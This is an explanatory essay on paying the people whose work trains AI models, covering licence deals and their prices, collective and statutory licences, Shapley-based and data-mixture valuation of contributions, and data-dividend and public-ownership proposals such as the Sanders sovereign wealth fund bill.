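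Publishers and AI developers are negotiating licences without knowing who would win in court. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) describes the stakes as very high for both, since a loss would threaten either the AI industry's business models or publishers' ability to charge for their content. Some of today's licence fees therefore protect developers against legal risk, and would probably fall if OpenAI won, though not to zero. The Department of Justice notes that publishers could still sell access to paywalled, proprietary and real-time material, which developers can't simply copy from the web.

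### Four ways to charge

Most licences so far are deals between one developer and one owner. The developer usually pays a fixed annual fee, or a single sum, for access over a few years. The owner keeps the rights and can license the same archive to someone else. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that News Corp takes part of its payment from OpenAI as credits for OpenAI's software, which makes it costly for News Corp to switch to another supplier. They also note that buyers can't judge any data without examining it, and may have copied it by then. That favours well-known sellers, because a developer already knows roughly what is in the *Wall Street Journal*, for example.

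Machine-readable terms are meant to let website owners license content without negotiating with each AI developer. An owner writes conditions, such as "no AI training" or "training for a fee", into a file that crawlers can read. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed in September 2025, lets an owner ask for payment per crawl or each time an AI answer draws on the page. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began testing a way to collect such payments in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server responds with a price. If the crawler accepts, it requests the page again and receives it, and Cloudflare charges the developer and pays the owner.

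Charging per crawl could bring income to bloggers whom no developer would contact about a license, but the sums may be tiny. At one cent a page, a post that 20 crawlers each fetched once a month would earn $2.40 a year, and a developer that wants the post only for training needs to fetch it just once. Charging also works only if crawlers identify themselves honestly and developers have some reason to comply. European Union law gives them a reason, because it lets companies mine text and data unless the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the American filing with Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, which says that a company selling a model in Europe should follow European copyright rules wherever it did the training.

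Under a collective licence, one organisation licenses the work of thousands of owners to developers. In music, a radio station already pays a society for the right to play its members' songs, and the society divides the money according to what stations played. The International Center for Law & Economics, in comments to a British government consultation, accepts that pooling rights would cut transaction costs but expects significant hurdles to remain. A society can license only what its members own, so a developer could still face claims from owners outside it. Dividing the fee would also be harder than in radio, because nobody can list the novels that helped a model to write a particular paragraph. In the United States, competition law also limits joint bargaining. The White House has encouraged Congress to consider collective systems while leaving aside whether developers must pay at all.

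Under a statutory licence, the law gives every developer access to copyrighted works in return for a set royalty, and copyright holders cannot refuse. India has the most developed proposal. In December 2025 a committee under its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade recommended letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Once developers earned money from a model, they would owe a share of the revenue as royalties, at a rate set by a government-appointed body. A single nonprofit would collect the money and pass it to creators through copyright societies. The committee published the proposal as a working paper for comment, and it would require a change in the law.

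If the rate were 1% and developers earned $10 billion from their models, the fund would be $100 million. Divided equally, it would pay $100 each to a million registered creators, or $10 each to 10 million. Startups would owe little until their revenue grew, which addresses the American worry about entry costs. But the author of an exceptional book couldn't negotiate a higher payment, so this kind of licence loses the price signal that supporters of enforceable rights wanted.

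In a non-binding resolution in early 2026, the European Parliament rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. It asked for fair payment and full disclosure of the works that developers use. The British government initially favoured an exception for AI training that would let copyright owners opt out. After protests from musicians and writers, it dropped that preference in March 2026 without choosing another option.

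### What the deals pay

Quartz collected many of the prices that companies or the press have reported. The table shows five of them as yearly amounts, along with the price that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give for books. It counts one-off payments in full in the year of the deal.

| Material | Seller | Amount for one year | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | News Corp | About $50 million | Average of a five-year deal with OpenAI |
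| News | New York Times | $20–25 million | Annual fee from Amazon |
| Forum posts | Reddit | About $60 million | Annual fee from Google |
| Academic publishing | Wiley | $23 million | One deal with an undisclosed technology company |
| Images | Shutterstock | $138 million | Revenue expected in 2024 from all AI licences |
| Books | HarperCollins | $5 million | Every 1,000 titles, at $5,000 a title |

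These sums are large for a publisher but small for an individual. If Reddit had shared Google's fee equally among the 50 million users Radsch counts, each would have received $1.20 a year. Musicians selling through independent labels get €0.30 to €2 a track, so a ten-song album brings in €3 to €20. Video pays better, at $1 to $4 a minute. A film-maker with 100 hours of unused footage could sell it for $6,000 to $24,000.

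Books allow the closest comparison between a licence and a settlement. The *Bartz* settlement comes to about $3,100 a book before legal fees. If author and publisher divide it equally, the author gets roughly $1,550, which an expert earning Mercor's average rate would make in 18 hours. HarperCollins also splits its $5,000 licence fee equally, so its authors get $2,500. For a biographer who spent 6,000 hours on a book, that is 42 cents an hour. If ten developers paid the same price, the biographer would get about $4 an hour. Licence fees could supplement an author's royalties, but they would not persuade many people to write a biography if readers had turned to AI instead.

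### Who gets the money, and for which work

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 publicly reported deals and found that very little of the money demonstrably reaches the people who made the data. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals, and news was the most common material. The parties kept the price secret in 57 deals. Only six deals mentioned sharing revenue with creators, and only one of those had a published figure, $2,500. Another 15 deals with known prices totalled $677 million, so the $2,500 is equivalent to less than $4 for every $1 million of that total. Reddit had disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, but the volunteers who wrote the posts received nothing.

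The sample probably misses many agreements, as the researchers acknowledge, because it leans towards large, English-language and American ones. It also doesn't show how publishers spend the money. A newspaper that spends its licence fee on reporters' salaries supports new reporting even if the contract doesn't mention reporters, and a count of revenue shares would miss this. But publishers don't have to spend the fee that way. *Le Monde* is a rare case where journalists are guaranteed a share, 25% of the paper's AI revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit to the journalists' union. The same share of News Corp's OpenAI deal would be about $12.5 million a year.

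Developers still appear to spend much less on licensing than on hourly work. Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was almost as much as the total value of all the priced deals Jia and colleagues found, several of which run for years. The comparison is rough because many prices are secret. Still, it suggests that developers are now willing to spend heavily on material they can order to specification, and that most of the growth is not in licences for existing work.

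A licence that pays once for an archive rewards past work, and it can encourage new work only if people expect another payment. Jia and colleagues found recurring payments in only three of the 73 deals. In news publishers' deals with published terms, the fees didn't appear to rise with use, retraining or the developer's later revenue. A publisher on a fixed fee earns no more from its AI customer if its reporters break an important story.

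Newer deals come closer to paying for new work. According to Quartz, publishers increasingly earn money when an AI system fetches a page to answer a question, and Reddit has discussed a contract under which it would earn more as its posts became more valuable to AI answers. The law may help these sellers more than those who license archives. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the New York court that training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. That distinction would let a news site charge for each day's new articles, but it would help a biographer much less, because readers may never ask a question that leads an AI system to retrieve the book.

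## Paying contributors a share of a model's earnings

Most licences pay a fixed amount, so the people whose work trained a model gain nothing more if it earns billions. Some economists and computer scientists propose giving contributors a continuing share of the model's earnings instead, much as songwriters collect royalties whenever people play their songs.

### Data as labour

In the 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed that companies should make a small payment when they profit from a person's data. In 2018 Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors made a fuller case in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* They argued that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online lives that belongs to whoever collects it. They proposed treating it as labour instead, so that the people who produce data have the main claim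 to what it earns. They expected this to spread the income and improve the data, because people who earn something from their data have a reason to make it good. They did not expect the largest companies to agree, since those companies already got data for free.

"Labour" describes some data better than other data. A lawyer who writes rubrics is working, but someone who answers a stranger's question on a forum isn't working for an AI developer and has a reason to answer without payment. The case for paying that person gets stronger when AI removes that reason, for example because strangers now ask a chatbot and the forum empties.

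Anthropic's leaders discussed a similar plan in the summer of 2021, months after the company's founding. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from RadicalxChange, a group Weyl founded, reports that an internal memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" circulated among them and later became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The memo's author argued that a few large companies train on the work of many people, keep the profits and eventually make that work obsolete. The author predicted that if nothing changed, AI companies would become more unpopular but keep taking data, creators would try to wall off their work, and governments would crack down on AI in general.

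In the memo, the author proposed giving data producers a share of the profits from the model they helped train. Contributors would hold equity in the model, as if it were a company, in proportion to their contributions. The author called this a sort of "guaranteed basic capital". Companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, then by custom, and finally because the law required it.

RadicalxChange doesn't know who wrote the memo, but attributes notes in its margins to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones. Amodei thought the industry might reach this arrangement eventually, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", and hoped that proposing it at the start would avoid this. The notes are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders took the idea seriously, but weak evidence that they meant to carry it out. Earlier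 that year the company had begun downloading pirated books. Judge Alsup wrote in the *Order on Fair Use* that Anthropic did this to avoid what Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog". The *Bartz* settlement gives authors no stake in any model.

No AI company has adopted the plan or publicly proposed it. RadicalxChange blames competition, since a company that hands out ownership in its models bears a cost that rivals avoid by training on the same material for free. Even a company that liked the plan would have reason to wait for the others. The group therefore wants Congress to exempt rights holders from antitrust law so that they can bargain jointly with developers, as American farmers have been able to do with buyers through cooperatives since 1922.

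Another problem is that equity in a model, unlike equity in a company, stops paying when the developer retires the model, and developers replace their models often. The next model may be trained on the old one's answers, and so benefit from a contributor's work without training on it directly. A lasting claim would have to cover the whole line of models or the company itself, which brings the proposal close to public ownership of AI firms.

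### What it would cost to write the data again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, give one basis for working out what contributors would be owed. They estimated the cost of paying people to write from scratch the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people would write at 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed, with no time allowed for thought. They set the wage at $3.85 an hour, the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries.

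These assumptions put the price of 1,000 words at about $2.14, so a trillion words would cost $2.1 billion and a 70,000-word novel would cost $150. Kandpal and Raffel chose low values so that nobody could accuse them of inflating the total. By their method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, whereas its publisher spent about $32 million on the 15th edition before printing.

Even so, for most of the models, the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. The ratio was 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the data with the annual revenue of ten developers. The cost exceeded 10% of revenue for eight of them and 100% for three.

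The estimate shows how much work people put into the data, but it is a poor guide to what a developer should pay. It values a page of spam the same as a page of a textbook. It also charges the full cost to every model, although data is nonrival and dozens of models learned from much of the same web text. If every developer paid the replacement cost, the writers would receive it dozens of times over. But the estimate also assumes a wage far below what most of the writers could earn, which makes it too low.

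Kandpal and Raffel don't expect developers to pay such sums in advance, because only the richest could. They suggest paying contributors royalties, a percentage of the model's revenue. As under the Indian proposal, a startup would owe little at first, and contributors to a very successful model could earn more than they would have from any fixed price.

They also illustrate the opposing view with a software engineer who reads a blog post about the Rust programming language, makes the company's software faster and gets a raise. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger part of the raise. This is a fair reply to the claim that anyone who profits from reading something owes its writer, but it is less convincing on whether people will keep writing blog posts. The blogger gained a reader, and perhaps some reputation or a job offer, whereas a model can give the same information to thousands of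 people who never visit the blog.

### Dividing the money

A share of revenue encourages new work only if each person's payment depends on what they contribute. If a developer divided $500 million equally among 50 million people, each would get $10 whether they wrote a careful guide or one sentence. Underpaying good work also hurts the developer. In the market described in *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, low prices drive the best annotators away, which makes the data worse and eventually the model too. Prices based on measured contribution keep those annotators in the market, but contribution is difficult to measure.

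The simplest measure of a person's contribution is leave-one-out value, which is the difference in performance between a model trained on everyone's data and one trained without that person's data. Meta's expert in the *Kadrey* case used this kind of measure for single books.

Suppose A and B hold nearly identical collections of medical records and C holds a collection of legal documents. A model trained on either set of records is worth $6 million, and training it on both adds no value because the model learns nothing new from the second set. A model trained only on C's documents is worth $4 million, and one trained on C's documents and at least one set of records is worth $10 million.

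Removing either A's or B's data alone from the full collection leaves a model still worth $10 million, so A and B each have a leave-one-out value of 0. Removing C's data lowers the model's value by $4 million, so C's leave-one-out value is $4 million. The method assigns the remaining $6 million to nobody, although the model would lose all of it if A and B both withdrew.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this gap. It treats contributors as if they arrive one at a time, with each receiving whatever their data adds to what is already there. Because the result depends on who comes first, the method averages over every possible order, of which there are six for three contributors.

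| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A and B each get $3 million, C gets $4 million, and the payments add up to the full $10 million. The general formula for contributor *i* is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*) ],

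where *n* is the number of contributors, *V* is the value of a model trained on a given group's data, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) sets out the properties that make the Shapley value attractive for payments. It distributes the whole value, treats equivalent contributors equally and gives nothing to anyone whose data never helps. The values for separate tasks also add up.

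These properties make the Shapley value a good way to divide money among people who have already contributed, but it works less well as an incentive. Suppose that a fourth person, D, arrives with another near-copy of A's records. The model is still worth $10 million, but A, B and D now get $2 million each, so D's payment comes out of A's and B's even though D has added nothing. If D is really B under a second name, B's income rises from $3 million to $4 million. The Shapley value therefore pays people to produce more of what the model already has instead of frontier data. Leave-one-out value would correctly give D nothing, but it also gives nothing to A, whose records might have been the first. A workable scheme would need to detect copies and perhaps keep a record of who contributed first.

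### Why the measurement is expensive

An exact calculation requires the value of every possible group of contributors, and *n* contributors form 2ⁿ groups. Twenty contributors form more than a million, and in principle each group requires training a new model. Nobody can do this for a large model with millions of contributors. Even leave-one-out value requires one additional training run per contributor.

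Researchers therefore use approximations. The method in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* averages over 64 random orders of arrival instead of all of them, and replaces the large model with small ones that take less compute to train. With 20 sources, it would need at most 1,280 training runs. But data may affect a small model differently from a large one, which has already learned most of what it can from common data.

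Other methods avoid retraining. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training item counted slightly more or less. *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, by Jiachen Wang and colleagues (2024), scores the data while the model is training. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each using a small batch of text. The method estimates how much each item in the batch improved the model at that step, then adds up the estimates across steps. This takes little more computation than ordinary training, but the scores apply only to that run. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, by Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), also proposes a score that needs no retraining.

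Scores that take less compute are useful for choosing data, where a developer only needs to know roughly which items are better, but payment requires more accuracy. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on music by training an audio model on the catalogues of 22 creators, then retraining without each catalogue to measure its true contribution. Two leading approximations ranked the creators similarly, but their scores differed by orders of magnitude, so a musician's income would depend mainly on which method the platform chose. One method got the direction of the relationship between score and true contribution wrong for six of the 22 creators, and the other for three.

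Zhang and colleagues then worked out which contract suits scores this noisy. They define a score's informativeness, *I*, as the average rise in true contribution per unit rise in the measured score. The benchmark royalty rate is *I*/*α*, limited to between 0 and 1, where *α* is how strongly a creator dislikes uncertain income. A fixed fee makes up the rest. With *α* = 2, a fairly precise score of *I* = 0.8 gives a royalty of 40% of the revenue credited to the catalogue, and a poor score of *I* = 0.1 gives 5%. With current methods, a fixed fee was best for nearly all the musicians. A second experiment with 100 catalogues of melodies and harmonies gave a similar result.

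In their model, a platform interested only in profit would choose a fixed fee however good the scores were, because it would have to pay musicians extra to accept an uncertain income. But this result assumes the catalogues are already finished, so it leaves out the main argument for a royalty, that it gives people a reason to make something new.

A source's contribution is easier to measure when an AI system looks things up to answer a question. Fortune (2026) describes Index, a scheme through which the startup Parallel intends to pay publishers according to a Shapley-based estimate of how much each source contributed to an agent's task. If an agent read five pages, there are only 32 combinations of pages to consider, and testing one doesn't require retraining a model. For now, the scheme covers agents that use Parallel's own tools, and it pays nothing for work that a model learned from in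 training.

### Using the data mixture and scaling laws

Weyl and Castro Fernandez, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, accept that the existing ways of valuing data are impractical. They argue that developers can make a reasonable estimate without pricing every item, using two things they already produce each time they train a model. Developers can use scaling laws to estimate how much of the model's value to credit to data, which sets the size of the contributors' pool. They can then divide the pool using the data mixture, meaning the proportions in which they combine different sources.

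The first step is to decide the size of the pool that contributors will share. A scaling law predicts a model's performance from the amounts of data and computing power. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) treats it as a production function, the kind of formula economists use to relate a factory's inputs to its output. A standard way to divide the output among the inputs is to compare how much a little more of each would add. Suppose 10% more data would raise a model's value by about 1%, and 10% more computing power would raise it by about 3%. If these are the only inputs, data accounts for a quarter of the value, so the pool for a model worth $2 billion is $500 million.

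Each source then gets a share of the $500 million equal to its share of the mixture. The proportions in the next table are invented, and the last column shows how much each source would get per million words it holds.

| Source | Share of mixture | Payment | Words available | Payment per million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 50% | $250 million | 5 trillion | $50 |
| Code | 20% | $100 million | 500 billion | $200 |
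| Social media comments | 20% | $100 million | 1 trillion | $100 |
| Journalism | 10% | $50 million | 100 billion | $500 |

Journalism gets five times as much per word as social media comments because the developer gave it far more weight than its small volume would suggest. Writers can see from the rates which kinds of work developers want, and calculating the rates costs almost nothing. A reporter who had written a million words would get $500, about what an expert earns in six hours at Mercor's average rate, and a commenter who had written 100,000 words would get $10.

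Both steps have weaknesses. Scaling laws predict a model's error rate, but Hao and Merrill (2026) point out in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* that nobody has established how better quality translates into revenue. A small improvement could decide which of two rival models customers buy, or make no difference to sales. It is also hard to separate the effect of data from that of computing power. Training the same model on twice as much text takes about twice the computation, so someone has to decide how much of the gain to credit to the text. A developer and a writers' group would probably choose different but defensible answers.

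There is a good economic argument for dividing the pool according to each source's share of the training mixture. A developer with a fixed training budget should keep replacing web pages with code until another swap no longer helps. At that point the last word of code adds as much as the last word of web text, so equal pay per training word gives each source its marginal value. But this works only if the developer has found the best mixture. *Data Mixture Optimization* describes the usual approach as intuition or costly trial and error. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) finds no widely accepted theory of which mixtures are good or why. Contributors' payments could therefore depend on a developer's guesses about the mixture.

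Even when the mixture is right, paying sources by their share of it can misstate their contributions if the sources interact. Adding code improves mathematical reasoning, for example, while some other combinations interfere with each other. Suppose that code alone is worth 3, mathematics papers alone are worth 2, and both together are worth 9. The Shapley value gives code 5 and mathematics 4, because it splits equally the extra 4 that they produce only together. If the best mixture contains four words of code for every word of mathematics, the mixture method gives code 7.2 and mathematics 1.8. It divides the total by how much of each source the developer should use, which can differ from how much of the value that source made possible.

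The proportions also change with the developer's aims. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, developed a way to predict the best mixture from a few small training runs, and the prediction depends on the target skills and training budget. This would take some of the guesswork out of choosing a mixture. It would also mean that a historian's payment could fall because a developer decided to build a better coding assistant, although prices in most markets also depend on what buyers want.

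Scarce data is the hardest case and the most important for encouraging new work. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that developers can usefully repeat a small specialised collection 15 to 20 times in a mixture. A collection of 100 billion words repeated 15 times takes up as much of the mixture as 1.5 trillion words used once, so the payment rule has to state whether repetitions count. Developers repeat material because they have run out of new material of that kind, so each word of another original article would be worth more than the average word in the mixture, and a rate based on the mixture would underpay it.

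The method fits post-training even less well. A rubric of a few hundred words would add almost nothing to a count of training words, no matter how many attempts it was used to score. The developer also chooses the mixture of training data, so if payments depended on that mixture, the developer would have a reason to use more free or model-generated text and less text from people with a claim to payment. Contributors would find this hard to challenge. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) points out that developers can test the quality of data by running scaling experiments, while the people who hold the data see only noisy signals of its worth.

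Weyl and Castro Fernandez's method is probably good enough to divide money between broad groups such as programmers and journalists, and an outside auditor could check the mixture. It doesn't show which programmer or journalist deserves the money, so each group would still need a data intermediary to divide its share using some other measure.

### Shares and the market for human work

Paying contributors a share can also change how a company treats the human work it sells. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like the stock-photo site Shutterstock, which sells creators' images alongside an AI generator trained on them. The model has two creators, one better than the other. If the platform pays nothing for training data, the weaker creator will leave and take her data with her unless she can sell images. To keep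 her data, the platform sets the price of human-made images low enough for her to find buyers.

Once the platform shares AI revenue with creators, the weaker creator's share is enough to keep her on the platform even if she sells nothing. The platform then raises the price of human-made images, and her remaining customers switch to the generator, although it is no better or cheaper than before. As AI improves, the platform raises the price further until the stronger creator loses her customers too. Both creators earn more than they would without the payments, but consumers are worse off.

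Whether this harms the supply of data depends on what creators have to do to stay. In the model, they have a cost of maintaining their content, and the share covers it. If that cost represents taking new photographs, the share supports new work, but if it represents only keeping an old portfolio online, creators can stop producing and still be paid. Luo and colleagues also find that paying creators in proportion to the quality of their data may not be enough to keep displaced creators whose data adds little. Equal shares keep them, but give no one an incentive to make better work.

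## A data dividend for everyone

Equal shares reward careful and careless contributors alike, but they remove the need to measure anyone's contribution. In the broadest version, a data dividend, AI firms pay into a public fund that benefits everyone, whether or not a model learned anything from them.

### The case for equal payment

In *The AI Dividend*, Raghavan and Schneier (2023) argue that generative AI needs a wide variety of data, so ordinary people's writing matters as well as professionals' work. They add that tracing whose words led to which answer would be difficult and invasive, since even the developers don't quite know how their models work. Paying people by how much they write would encourage "endless drivel", some of it written by AI.

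The California Data Dividends Working Group's *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020) makes a related argument against having people sell their data individually. The group feared that poor people would sell their privacy to make ends meet, and that official estimates of each person's "data value" would create new inequalities. It preferred to treat data as a collective resource. With an equal dividend, the charge is based on the total value of the collection, so no one has to estimate each item's marginal value.

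The usual model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives a quarter of the royalties from the state's oil, gas and minerals and pays every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. The National Taxpayers Union's *Data dividend proposals would leave consumers as the ones who pay* calls this a bad comparison. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute explains that funds like Alaska's hold money from resources the government already owned or controlled. Nobody owns all of human knowledge in that way. Unlike oil, data is also nonrival, so one person's use leaves just as much for others. The claim that the public deserves a share therefore rests more on fairness than on ownership.

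### California and Gyeonggi

Governor Gavin Newsom brought the idea into American politics in February 2019, when he said in a speech that Californians should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). He didn't specify a tax base or rate in the speech, and KQED, a Californian broadcaster, noted that he hadn't indicated whether the money would come from a tax or reach people as a refund.

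The working group, whose members included Vincent, tried to fill the gap, and the Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works* is the final version of its plan. The plan would tax companies on their "data dependence", meaning how much their business relies on collecting and storing user data. Companies would pay for each user above a threshold, so this charge would fall only on those that rely most on data. They would also pay tax when they sold personal data. The group put more weight on building flexible institutions than on fixing a rate. The money would go to education, public internet access, computing infrastructure and savings accounts for all, rather than to cheques for individuals.

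Gyeonggi Province in South Korea did pay individuals for their data. Its data on the use of its local currency cards included cardholders' age, region and shopping preferences. According to the province's *The virtuous circle of data value* (2020), it supplied this data to universities, research institutes and companies studying how to revive traditional markets, then divided the proceeds equally among cardholders after deducting a processing fee. In February 2020 it credited 120 won, about 10 US cents, to each of 360,782 cards whose holders had agreed to the use of their data (Gyeonggi Province, 2020), for a total of about 43 million won, or roughly $36,000.

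The payment shows that a government can run a data dividend, but it is weak evidence about incentives, because 10 cents is too little to change how people shop and the data was a by-product of shopping they would have done anyway. Governor Lee Jae-myung hoped that the private sector and central government would follow. Lee became South Korea's president in 2025, and in May 2026 his policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested a nationwide "citizen dividend". Kim wanted to pay for it with unexpectedly high taxes from chipmakers during the AI boom, without a new charge on data. The president's office called this a personal view, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026).

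### A fee on every generated word

Raghavan and Schneier propose charging AI companies $0.001 for every word their models generate, with similar fees for images and other output. American companies with revenue of $10 million a year or less would be exempt, but foreign companies of any size would pay, so nobody could avoid the fee by moving abroad. The Department of Commerce would pay out the fund every quarter in equal shares, keeping at most 1% for administration. In return, companies would receive a licence to train on public data.

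The authors expected a dividend of a couple of hundred dollars a year. Paying $200 to each of 340 million Americans would cost $68 billion. At $0.001 a word, that would require 68 trillion words a year, which is 200,000 for every American, or about 550 a day. The policy outline limits payment to adults, of whom there are about 265 million, which would lower the total to about 53 trillion words.

The fee of $1 per 1,000 generated words is small compared with the cost of human writing. Even at the very low wage that Kandpal and Raffel assumed, people would charge more than $2 to type that many words. But the fee is very large compared with the cost of generated writing. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI charged software developers about $0.002 for 750 words from GPT-3.5. The fee on those words would be $0.75, about 375 times as much. Raghavan and Schneier reply that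 even a fee of 100 times the cost of generation would probably leave most uses affordable. This is plausible for a short letter but much less so for an AI agent, which may write a great deal that nobody reads. If an agent generated a million words while fixing a program, the fee would be $1,000.

### Public ownership of AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking shares in AI companies instead of charging for output. The summary of his bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets out a one-time tax equal to 50% of a company's equity, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, and to others once their receipts reached that level. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business within 90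 days. The shares would go into a state-owned investment fund, which would pay out 5% of its value every year.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices. A 5% payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. Under the bill, the payout is also meant to support health care, education and housing, but paying everyone $1,030 would use up all of it.

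The fund could also lack the cash for the payout. Munis (2026) points out in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* that many of the most valuable AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were not profitable. Asked about this, Sanders replied, "We will see what happens", and said that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. But unprofitable companies are unlikely to pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, the public's stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. That could still work if share prices rose quickly, since the remaining shares would be worth more.

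Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced it.

Some AI companies favour a smaller public stake. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, one of several policy ideas the company calls "early and exploratory". By July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a donation of between 1% and 5% of its equity to start the fund, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The fund would invest in both AI firms and companies that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes a wider version in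 which all the leading AI companies would give 5%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that the public should have equity but that 50% was too much.

A smaller stake would pay people much less. If half of the companies in Sanders's plan is worth $7 trillion, 5% of them is worth $700 billion, and at the same payout rate each American would receive about $100 a year. If OpenAI alone gave 5% and were worth $1 trillion, each would receive about $7 a year.

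RadicalxChange suggests another form of public claim, called partial common ownership. A developer would declare a price for its most capable model, pay a regular fee to a public fund based on that price, and have to sell the model to anyone who offered that price. With a 5% annual fee, a developer that declared its model's full value of $20 billion would owe $1 billion a year. Declaring $10 billion would halve the fee but let a rival buy the model for half its value. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer. RadicalxChange admits that the method suits land better than AI, because the operator willing to pay most for a model may be the one that would exploit it most aggressively.

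### A tax that licensed data can reduce

After the Sanders proposal, Vincent (2026) returned to the data dividend with a "presumptive commons-rent tax". The commons here means knowledge that no single firm produced, such as Wikipedia, open-source code, public posts and the records of how people use websites. Rents are earnings beyond what a company needs to cover its costs and make a normal return. The tax office would presume that a share of an AI company's rents came from the commons, and that share would be larger for more capable models. The company could reduce the share by proving that its model's abilities came from fairly acquired data.

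In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rents and the presumed share is 50%, so $5 billion is taxable. If the company can account for half of the data that made the system capable, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. Vincent doesn't set a tax rate, but at an illustrative 20%, the tax would fall from $1 billion to $500 million.

As evidence, the company would have to list its data sources and record how it acquired each one, for example under a licence or through a data union. It would then show how much it used each source, at which stage of training and how often it repeated the material. Finally, it would run experiments to test how changing or removing sources affected the model's abilities. Independent auditors would check the evidence, and public tax authorities would set the rules. Vincent would also reduce the tax for companies that give back to the commons,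 for example with data, model weights or money for Wikipedia's upkeep.

The main designs differ widely in what they tax and how much they would pay.

| Design | What is charged | Rate | Recipients | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyeonggi Province | Income from card data | All, after a fee | Cardholders who agreed | About $0.10, paid once |
| Raghavan and Schneier | Generated words | $0.001 a word | US adults | About $200 |
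| Sanders bill | Shares in large AI companies | 50%, once | US public | About $1,030 |
| Altman's wider plan | Shares in leading AI companies | 5%, donated | US citizens | Up to about $100 |
| Vincent | Presumed rents from the commons | Not set | National or global funds | About $3 per $10 billion of rents, at a 20% tax |

### Would a dividend bring out new data?

An equal payment gives people little incentive to produce data, because they receive the same amount whether they spend the year writing up faults in bridges or write nothing. If an engineer's reports improved models enough to add $1 million to the fund, dividing that among 340 million people would raise the engineer's own payment by about a third of a cent. Raghavan and Schneier deliberately separated payment from work to avoid rewarding drivel, but this also stops the dividend from rewarding good work.

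Their plan could even weaken an existing incentive. If joining the fund gives a company permission to train on public data, it has less reason to buy a licence from a news site. Without that sale, the site would lose income, and its reporters would get the same $200 as everyone else. The effect would be small if courts decide that training on public material is fair use, because companies wouldn't need a licence anyway.

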